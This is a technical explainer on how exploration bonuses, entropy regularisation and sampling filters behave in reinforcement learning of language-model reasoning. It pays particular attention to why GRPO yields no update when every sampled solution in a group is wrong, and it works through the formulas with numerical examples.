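# Exploration bonuses and diversity objectives in reinforcement learning of language-model reasoning, and their limits when no sampled solution is correct

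## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason, and what exploration means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its behavior a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. The model writes many attempted solutions to a problem, a checking program marks each one right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more probable. This process depends on the model sometimes producing a right solution on its own. Exploration bonuses and diversity objectives change the training to push the model toward a wider range of attempts. These methods have difficulty with problems for which none of the sampled attempts is correct.

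### From a problem to an update

Each training problem comes with a known answer or, in programming, a set of tests. A rollout is one sampled solution, including the written reasoning and the final answer. A program called the verifier checks the final answer against the known answer or the tests and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution with flawed reasoning still earns the full reward if its final answer is correct. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

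A policy is a learner's rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the language model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard reinforcement learning terms to language models. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is typically zero until the solution ends. Adding a given token to a given state always produces the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's token probabilities.

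The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A policy-gradient method works out which small change to the model's parameters would make each sampled rollout more probable, multiplies that change by a signed weight called the advantage, and averages the results:

update = average over rollouts of (advantage × gradient of the rollout's log-probability)

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. That leaves the question of how to set the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and measures each one against the others:

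A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage, A_i. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and scored them with a learned reward model. The formula is the same with a verifier, but each reward is either 0 or 1.

In a group of 8 rollouts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation; dividing by G − 1 instead of G gives +2.47 and −0.35. If four of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1 when dividing by G, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one. Part of this difference comes from dividing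 by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that groups with nearly all answers wrong, or nearly all right, have a small standard deviation, which makes the advantages larger. In a group with no success, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

GRPO also restrains the update in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio of its new to its old value leaves a narrow band around 1. The KL penalty reduces the training objective by an amount that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model at the start of training.

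### Success on the first try and success within k tries

Let p be the success probability, the chance that one rollout from the current model solves a given problem. The chance that k independent rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is simply p. For a benchmark, researchers average over its problems. Large k brings out small differences among hard problems. In an example from Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, a problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@256 of 0.92, and one with p = 0.0001 has a pass@256 of 0.025, though both look hopeless on a single try.

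An evaluator cannot observe p directly, so they draw n rollouts and count the c correct ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that substituting c/n for p in the formula gives consistently low estimates. The unbiased alternative is the probability that k rollouts drawn without replacement from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. However, no estimator can reliably detect a p much below 1/n. A problem with p = 0.001 yields no success in 256 samples about 77 percent of the time. Calling a problem unsolved therefore means only that no correct solution appeared in a given number of samples, and p may still be above zero.

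Training reliably raises pass@1, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it could also lower pass@k. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning, across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128. Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on another benchmark, GSM8K, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

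Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls because a benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the base model solves with probability 0.5 and 0.01, and training moves these to 0.9 and 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from about 0.26 to 0.45. Pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.51, because the model almost always solves the first problem within 256 samples both before and after training, but after training it rarely solves the second. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) interprets the results of Yue and colleagues as this kind of polarization of success probabilities.

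Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proposes a mechanism by which training on correct answers could make some problems harder for the model. In this model, the policy spreads a fixed total of probability over solution strategies that many problems share, so reinforcing one strategy takes probability from the rest. Liu's theorem states that if each strategy is the only one that solves some problem, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Without that condition, a strategy at least as good as the others on every problem can gain probability without lowering success on any of them. Exact gradient updates would also lower success on none if every problem had its own independent policy. The theorem doesn't specify which problems become harder, and pass@k at large k suffers only if the losses are on hard problems.

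Yang looked at where it falls in practice and found the drop confined to a small set of problems. On 1,060 competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at large k. For each trained model, the whole deficit came from 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once in 128 tries and the trained model never solved. Most other hard problems had become easier. For example, the base model solved each of two problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 14 times in 128. After training, one model solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. On the lost problems, the trained models kept returning to one wrong answer, which made up more than half of their rollouts. This pattern differs from what a general loss of unlikely solutions would produce.

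The loss does not occur in every model, and it is not very large. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported deficit in the same test. Some of the published crossings also look fragile, because rollouts cut off at a length limit count as wrong, and base models exceed the limit more often than trained ones. In Yang's GRPO runs, the trained models dropped below the base model near k = 200 and stayed below it up to k = 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. One of those runs had gained 23 percentage points at k = 1. Still, once a model has settled into a single wrong answer to a problem, further training of the same sort will struggle to correct it. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that answers became less varied even on problems the model had yet to solve.

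### Exploration before language models

The worry that a learner will settle too early long predates language models. It arises most simply in the multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and learns only whether that visitor clicked. A site that always shows the headline with the best record can get stuck, because it never again shows a good headline that drew no clicks from its first few readers.

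Optimism under uncertainty is the classic remedy: treat each option as being as good as the evidence still allows. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces the idea to Lai and Robbins in 1985, and its simplest implementation, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer in 2002. In the textbook version, UCB1 picks the option with the largest value of

average reward so far + √(2 log T / n)

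where n is the number of times the learner has tried that option and T is the total number of rounds. With T = 1,000, an option that has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries scores about 0.97. One that has averaged 0.4 over 4 tries scores about 2.26, so the algorithm goes for the barely tried one. The added term is the exploration bonus. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it as a bound that, with high probability, exceeds the error in the estimated reward. It shrinks like 1/√n as evidence accumulates.

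Video games posed a harder version of the problem. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play, and an agent that presses buttons more or less at random may never find one. Researchers call such rewards sparse. In principle, the bandit idea still applies, with a bonus proportional to 1/√N added to the game's reward, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the same situation before. In practice, an exact screen almost never recurs, so N is nearly always zero, and a raw count can't be used to distinguish a new room from a familiar one in which an enemy is two pixels further left.

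Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far, and calculated how much that probability would rise if the same screen appeared once more. A rise from 1 percent to 2 percent gives a pseudo-count of about 1, while a rise from 1 percent to 1.01 percent gives about 99. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their agent consistently explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Most earlier agents had averaged a score close to zero.

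*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes a bonus without a density model. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict that list on the screens the agent has seen. Its prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks with exposure, so the error can serve as the bonus. An agent that instead earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can keep watching a television showing static indefinitely, because static is random. Predicting the fixed network's output avoids this problem, since the same screen always produces the same output.

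The best of these agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's reward, still found more than half of them. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for using a bonus where no attempt earns a reward. How the methods rank is less certain. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent and found that the older pseudo-counts matched the newer methods on Montezuma's Revenge, though its version of random network distillation lacked some of the original's supporting techniques.

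### What changes when the learner writes text

Unlike the Atari agents, which started with no knowledge, a language model starts from pretraining on a vast amount of text, which already gives correct solutions to many problems a useful probability. Yue and colleagues drew correct solutions to hard problems from base models within 128 or 1,024 samples. Sampling random strings of tokens would also eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of tries. Pretraining thus greatly narrows the search before reinforcement learning begins, and a bonus that drives the model away from familiar text may also cause it to lose the benefit of that pretraining.

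Counting exact sequences is even less useful here than counting was in Atari. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token passages, and a rollout can run to thousands of tokens. Almost every rollout is new, so a bonus for new sequences would reward all of them about equally, including those that only reword the same idea. A workable bonus therefore has to treat some different sequences as the same. Song and colleagues count final answers. Other methods in the survey by Yang and colleagues measure how surprising individual tokens are, or how unfamiliar a whole line of reasoning is. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score for surprising tokens by writing incoherently.

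The purpose of exploring also differs. Once a news site knows its best headline, it only loses by showing any other. But someone who can run tests on twenty candidate programs gains from a model whose twenty attempts differ, even if each attempt is a little less likely to work. Song and colleagues therefore distinguish historical exploration, which covers more different answers over the whole of training, from batch exploration, which produces different answers within one group. They say that historical exploration improves pass@1 but does not guarantee that the finished model gives varied output, and that batch exploration improves pass@k but does not necessarily widen the range of answers the model tries during training.

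## What happens when every rollout is wrong

More varied rollouts help GRPO only if their rewards differ. When every rollout is wrong, the rewards are all the same, so the problem adds nothing to the reward part of the update.

### Why the update vanishes

Take a group of 8 rollouts that are all wrong. Each reward is 0, so the group's mean is 0, and each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so the advantage formula would divide 0 by 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoid this by adding a small positive constant ε to the denominator:

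A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε) = (0 − 0) / (0 + ε) = 0

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to 0 whenever the standard deviation of the rewards is 0. The update sums the rollouts' gradients, each multiplied by its advantage, so the sum is also 0.

A higher learning rate can't help, since it only multiplies zero by a larger number. A harsher score for failure doesn't help either. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and academic partners, scores wrong rollouts −1 instead of 0, but the mean of an all-wrong group is then also −1, so each rollout's difference from the mean is still 0. The differences are also 0 when every rollout is correct.

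Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update for any number of successes. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Multiplying these by the rollouts' gradients and averaging over the group leaves a common factor of k(G − k)/(G²σ). Since σ² = k(G − k)/G², that factor is σ itself, and so

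update = σ × (average gradient of the correct rollouts − average gradient of the wrong rollouts)

The bracket sets the direction of the update, toward the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones, and σ sets its strength. In a group of 8, σ is 0.33 with one success, 0.43 with two and 0.5 with four. A lone success gets a large advantage, but its group has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split one. The difference is larger in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is σ², which is 0.11 with one success and 0.25 with four. With no successes, σ is 0 and there are no correct rollouts to define a direction. The identity is exact for the first update after sampling and omits clipping and the KL penalty.

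The model can still change on a step when all of a problem's rollouts fail, because the gradient of the KL penalty doesn't depend on the advantages. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training a model for operations research, points out that this term stays active in groups with equal rewards. However, it only pulls the model back toward the reference copy and contains no information about how to solve the problem. Several recent training recipes, including *DAPO*, leave it out.

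Updates from other problems in the batch also change the parameters that all problems share, so they may raise or lower p on the unsolved problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that training on easier problems alongside hard ones gave little benefit on the hard ones. The remaining possibility is to treat some wrong rollouts differently from others, through either an exploration bonus or a method that assigns unequal advantages to failures.

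### The odds of a first success

If each rollout is correct with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts contains at least one correct solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, which is pass@k with k = G. When p is small, this is close to G × p.

| Success probability p | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
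| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

At p = 0.001, about 1 in 125 groups of 8 contains a success. Training runs rarely visit a problem 125 times. In a 1,000-step run in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GRPO went through its roughly 85,000 problems about 1.5 times. If p stayed at 0.001 throughout such a run, a problem sampled in groups of 8 would have about a 1 percent chance of even one success. The paper's groups of 128 would raise this to about 17 percent.

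A long record of failure can't distinguish such a problem from one with p exactly zero, but it does put an upper limit on p. Setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero successes in 128 samples bounds p below about 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, because any larger p would produce 128 straight failures less than 5 percent of the time. Zero in 512 bounds it below about 0.6 percent. Cai and colleagues place a problem in their hardest category, "Beyond", when no correct answer appears within 256 samples. By the same bound, such a problem could still have a p of up to about 1.2 percent, and at that rate about one in eleven groups of 8 samples would contain a success.

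The distinction matters for claims that more sampling is useless. Bay and Yearick analyzed Big-Math, 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model never solved 4.0 percent of them, and Bay and Yearick treat those problems as giving no signal at any group size. But 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6 percent per attempt, and at that rate nearly a third of groups of 8 attempts would contain a success.

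The bound also applies to one problem at a time. Among 1,000 problems with p = 2.3 percent, about 50 would fail all 128 attempts by chance. So a set of unsolved problems drawn from a large pool will usually include some with p above the bound.

Even a good estimate of p holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. The token limit matters because rollouts cut off there normally count as wrong. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes an all-wrong group of 8 on a task where the model could run code. Four rollouts hit the 8,192-token limit without running any code, and a fifth hit it after one failed attempt. The other three settled on a wrong program.

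*SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports that the solve rate on its validation problems fell from 46.6 to 33.1 percent after a switch to a format with extended reasoning, with no change to the model's weights. In 98 of the 354 responses, the model reached the 16,384-token limit before finishing its reasoning. After 40 more updates, only 42 responses were unfinished, and the solve rate had risen to 49.4 percent. The switch also changed the scoring procedure and produced some empty reasoning sections, so the token limit was not the only cause of the drop.

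Qu and colleagues found that problems a model fails because it runs out of tokens often pose no real exploration challenge, because the model learns to compress its reasoning. They therefore allowed up to 32,000 tokens when deciding which problems were hard. *DAPO* instead left rollouts that hit the token limit out of the update, which raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30 to 36 percent.

### How common all-wrong groups are

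Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems released with *DAPO*. With 32 attempts per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half of the problems. By the bound above, 32 failures rule out only a p above about 9 percent, so the unsolved problems probably include both moderately hard ones and ones the model has almost no chance of solving.

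The share varies with the model and the problems. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on a different set of mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. About 34 percent of problems had no correct rollout with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 24 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of 8 rollouts on Big-Math would have equal rewards, but this figure includes groups in which every rollout is correct.

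Zhang and colleagues also measured how the share of all-wrong problems relates to performance. They compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints, dividing each version's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. The share correlated strongly with this relative score (−0.86), but that doesn't show that all-wrong groups cause poor performance. A better model solves more of its training problems, so the share would fall as the model improved even if all-wrong groups did no harm.

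Their own method, AERO, gives somewhat more direct evidence. It samples 8 rollouts per problem, then adds two at a time to each problem with no correct rollout until one succeeds or the budget runs out. The share of all-wrong problems fell from 34 to 26 percent on the smaller model and from 24 to 18 percent on the larger one. Average test accuracy rose only from 34.0 to 34.5 percent on the smaller model, which could easily be chance, and from 46.9 to 48.0 percent on the larger one. AERO also changes which rollouts enter the update, so even these small gains may not come entirely from the problems that the extra rollouts solved. The method's main benefit was cutting total computation roughly in half.

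### Discarding the groups: dynamic sampling

Generating an all-wrong group takes as much time and compute as generating a useful one. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which generating rollouts took from about 70 to more than 90 percent of the time in each training step. Groups with no signal also reduce the number of problems that contribute to each update, which makes the update noisier.

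*DAPO* introduced the standard response, dynamic sampling. The trainer samples more problems than it needs, discards every group whose rollouts are all wrong or all correct, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The method was originally aimed mainly at all-correct groups, which become more common as training goes on. Adding it to the system's other techniques raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50 percent. Later work has adopted the same filter. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for instance, replaces each discarded problem with a fresh one.

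*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling reaches the same accuracy in fewer training steps, but each step requires more rollouts. Kim and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with plain GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, sampling three times as many problems as they needed. With dynamic sampling, generating rollouts took 2.64 times as long and a whole step 1.83 times as long. In a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling needed 2.70 million rollouts to reach GRPO's best accuracy, while GRPO needed 1.56 million.

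Dynamic sampling changes very little for an unsolved problem. The problem contributed nothing before, and now another problem takes its place in the batch. The trainer may return to the unsolved problem on a later pass through the data, but the chance of sampling a correct solution is no higher unless p has risen.

Some filters also exclude problems that the model occasionally solves. Kim and colleagues propose a method that first draws a small pilot sample for each problem and postpones any problem with a success rate below 12.5 percent. With their 16 pilot rollouts, a problem with one success scores 6.25 percent, so the trainer sets it aside until the next pass. They found that removing this threshold slightly lowered final accuracy, so the rule makes sense for improving average accuracy with a limited number of rollouts. It's a poor fit for extending the range of problems a model can solve,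 because that requires training on the rare successes the rule sets aside.

### Additive and gated bonuses

Exploration bonuses differ in how they treat wrong rollouts. A gated bonus goes only to correct ones. In *ExTra*, Hu and colleagues compare the meaning of each new solution with that of other solutions to the same problem, and reward it for being dissimilar:

bonus = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − similarity to the closest other solution)

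In an all-wrong group the first factor is always 0, so there is no bonus and still no gradient. Hu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they don't want to train the model to fail in diverse ways. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) restricts its novelty bonus to correct rollouts for much the same reason. A gated bonus might still help with an unsolved problem indirectly, by preserving a variety of methods on problems the model can solve.

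An additive bonus goes to wrong rollouts too. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests one on a model that looks up documents to answer questions:

total reward = task reward + 0.1 × novelty

Novelty is 1 if no other rollout in the batch retrieved the same set of passages, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that two rollouts in an all-wrong group of 8 earn the bonus. Each has a total reward of 0.1, so the group's mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. GRPO then gives the two novel rollouts advantages of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. It would assign the same advantages if two of the 8 rollouts were correct and no bonus were applied.

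The bonus was meant to be a tenth the size of the task reward, and in a mixed group the task reward does dominate. In an all-wrong group, however, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1, and the bonus controls the whole update. This makes experiments harder to interpret. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), which adds extra scores to a reward based on majority voting, acknowledges that its comparisons can't fully separate the value of those scores from the effect of making equal rewards unequal.

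A designer can avoid this by adding the bonus after normalization. *Count Counts* (2025) scales its count-based bonus by a coefficient and adds it directly to the advantage, so the bonus keeps its intended size relative to the normalized reward. The order also matters when every rollout earns the same bonus. Subtracting the mean cancels a bonus that was added beforehand, so the gradient is zero again, but a bonus added afterward raises the probability of every rollout in the group even though all of them are wrong.

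A nonzero gradient isn't necessarily useful. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested this on all-correct groups by adding artificial failures, which gave every real rollout the same positive advantage. All versions did worse than ordinary GRPO because the artificial failures gave no information about which solutions were better. In an all-wrong group, an additive bonus does distinguish between rollouts, but it does so by novelty, so it brings the model closer to a solution only if the unusual failures are more promising than the common ones.

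How much an exploration method can help with an unsolved problem therefore depends first on whether its bonus is additive or gated. If the bonus is additive, the next question is which wrong rollouts its gradient makes more likely when all the rewards are zero, and whether those are any closer to a correct solution.

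## Entropy bonuses and other ways to keep sampling random

The simplest additive bonus for a language model rewards randomness in its choice of tokens. Researchers adopted it because ordinary training makes those choices less and less random. Several newer methods are designed to maintain randomness by changing the clipping or the advantages instead, but most of them have no effect when every sampled solution in a group is wrong.

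### How random a model's choices are

At each position in a rollout, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v and the logarithm is natural. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If all four have a probability of 0.25, it is log 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. For 100,000 tokens the maximum is about 11.5. Training logs usually show the average over all positions in the sampled rollouts.

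Entropy varies widely around that average. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in response to AIME problems. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The low-entropy positions mostly finished a word or a formula, while the high-entropy ones held words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning can branch. Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens.

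They tested the idea by changing the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. At a temperature of 2, the 0.97 in the four-token example becomes 0.77. Raising the temperature moderately at forking tokens improved the model's scores. Raising it at the other tokens worked much worse and could produce nonsense.

### Why entropy collapses

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Without a countermeasure, entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

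It happens because training mostly reinforces tokens the model already prefers. For a small update of size η, one version of the theory gives

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p(v), A(v))

where A(v) is the advantage of choosing token v, and the covariance measures whether likelier tokens also have higher advantages. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only the first leads to a correct answer. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is about +0.20, and entropy falls. If only the second token leads to a correct answer, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.20, and entropy rises.

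A pretrained model's confident choices tend to be right, so the first case is more common. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, which suggests easy problems cause most of the fall in entropy.

The derivation assumes that an update can adjust each token's probability in each context separately, which isn't true of a neural network, but the approximation still works well in practice. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested a more general form, based on the actual changes in the model's token scores, on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall for 42 of them.

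Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating validation accuracy R to entropy:

R = b − a × exp(H)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy would be 27 percent at an entropy of 0.5 and 38 percent at 0.1, and could not exceed 40 percent. The researchers used only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy 200 steps later, with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points on mathematics and 1.9 on code.

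Cui and colleagues interpret the curve relating entropy to accuracy as a trade of entropy for reward, which ends when the entropy runs out. The curve alone can't establish this, because entropy falls and accuracy rises over the same run, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. They also found no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level they imposed, and don't regard the curve as a universal law.

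Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. The GTPO method drove entropy almost to zero early in training. When the 7-billion-parameter models always chose the most likely token, the one trained with GTPO still solved 71.0 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 71.8 percent for GRPO. The gap was larger in pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, at 89.6 percent against 93.0. Very low entropy may therefore lower accuracy more over many attempts than on a single one, though each result comes from a single training run.

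### Adding entropy to the objective

The traditional remedy is to add the average entropy to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = GRPO objective + β × average entropy

The coefficient β is hard to set. On Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy over the other runs. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that an entropy term introduced new trade-offs and gave little sustained improvement.

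Some methods adjust the entropy coefficient during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version in which the entropy term is active only while entropy is below a threshold. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step below the threshold and shrinks by the same amount at each step above it. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports that an adaptive coefficient beat its baselines on both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics. Similarly, *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) keeps entropy above a lower bound when training on only a few examples, and *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) sets the coefficient for an image generator from the gap between target and measured entropy.

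Jiang and colleagues instead penalize the distance from a target, in a method called SIREN:

objective = GRPO-style objective − β × (average entropy − target)²

SIREN pushes entropy toward a target, the model's own entropy at the start of training. It computes entropy only over the likeliest tokens at each position, the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and averages it only over the positions where it is highest. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it can also lower entropy that rises above the target.

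### Restraining the tokens that cause the collapse

Cui and colleagues looked for the tokens responsible for the fall in entropy. For each sampled token i, they computed

c_i = (log p_i − average log p) × (A_i − average A)

and found that a tiny minority had extreme values. The average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02 percent averaged 5.65. Their two remedies act only on such tokens. Clip-Cov picks a few at random from those with a c between 1 and 5, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest c and adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from the values they had when the model wrote the rollouts.

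On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 38.6 percent with GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. The gains were larger on Qwen2.5-32B, where GRPO reached 45.8 percent, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. KL-Cov raised the 32B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 21.8 to 36.8 percent.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, recommends Clip-Cov but reports that it slows collapse without always preventing it. In one run, response length collapsed after an early gain. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy only fluctuated.

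### Raising the upper clipping bound

GRPO usually updates the model several times on the same rollouts, and the upper clipping bound is normally 1.2 times a token's old probability. As *DAPO* points out, this hardly restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, since 1.2 × 0.9 is already above 1, but it holds a token with a probability of 0.01 to 0.012. *DAPO* therefore uses separate bounds:

1 − 0.2 ≤ new probability / old probability ≤ 1 + 0.28

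The rare token's probability can now reach 0.0128. If the bound held exactly and every update favored the token, its probability would pass 0.5 after 16 batches of rollouts, compared with 22 under the old bound. *DAPO* left the lower bound unchanged because loosening it would let the probabilities of unwanted tokens fall to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this with experiments: removing the upper bound raised entropy, and removing the lower bound reduced it.

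On Qwen2.5-32B, the change raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36 to 38 percent. The effect on entropy can be much larger. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.34 with the higher bound and 0.03 without it. The change can also raise entropy too much for stable training. Cui and colleagues saw early improvement followed by instability and declining accuracy, and in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) entropy rose throughout a 200-step run on Qwen3-14B-Base.

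### Using entropy to choose what to reinforce

The method in *Reasoning with Exploration* uses entropy as a guide to which tokens matter, without trying to raise it. It adds a term to each token's advantage:

new advantage = A + min(α × H, |A| / κ)

For GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. In a group of 8 with one success, the correct rollout's advantage is +2.65, and a token with an entropy of 1 would rise to +3.05. In a wrong rollout, the cap limits the increase to half of 0.38, so a token with the same entropy goes from −0.38 to −0.19. Training therefore reinforces uncertain steps more in correct solutions and penalizes them less in wrong ones.

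The calculation treats the entropy H as a constant, so the update doesn't push entropy up. Reinforcing an uncertain choice makes the model more certain of it, and after 2,000 steps entropy was 0.17, half that of the GRPO baseline.

Cheng and colleagues measured pass@1 gains of 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO. Pass@256 rose from 46.7 to 56.7 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 50.0 to 53.3 percent on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME has 30 problems, so these gains amount to three problems and one problem. The untrained model's pass@256 on the 2024 AIME was 66.7 percent, so the method recovered about half of what GRPO had lost.

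Wang and colleagues apply a simpler rule. They rank tokens by entropy and use only the top 20 percent in the update:

update = average of (1 if H is in the top 20 percent, otherwise 0) × A × gradient of the token's log-probability

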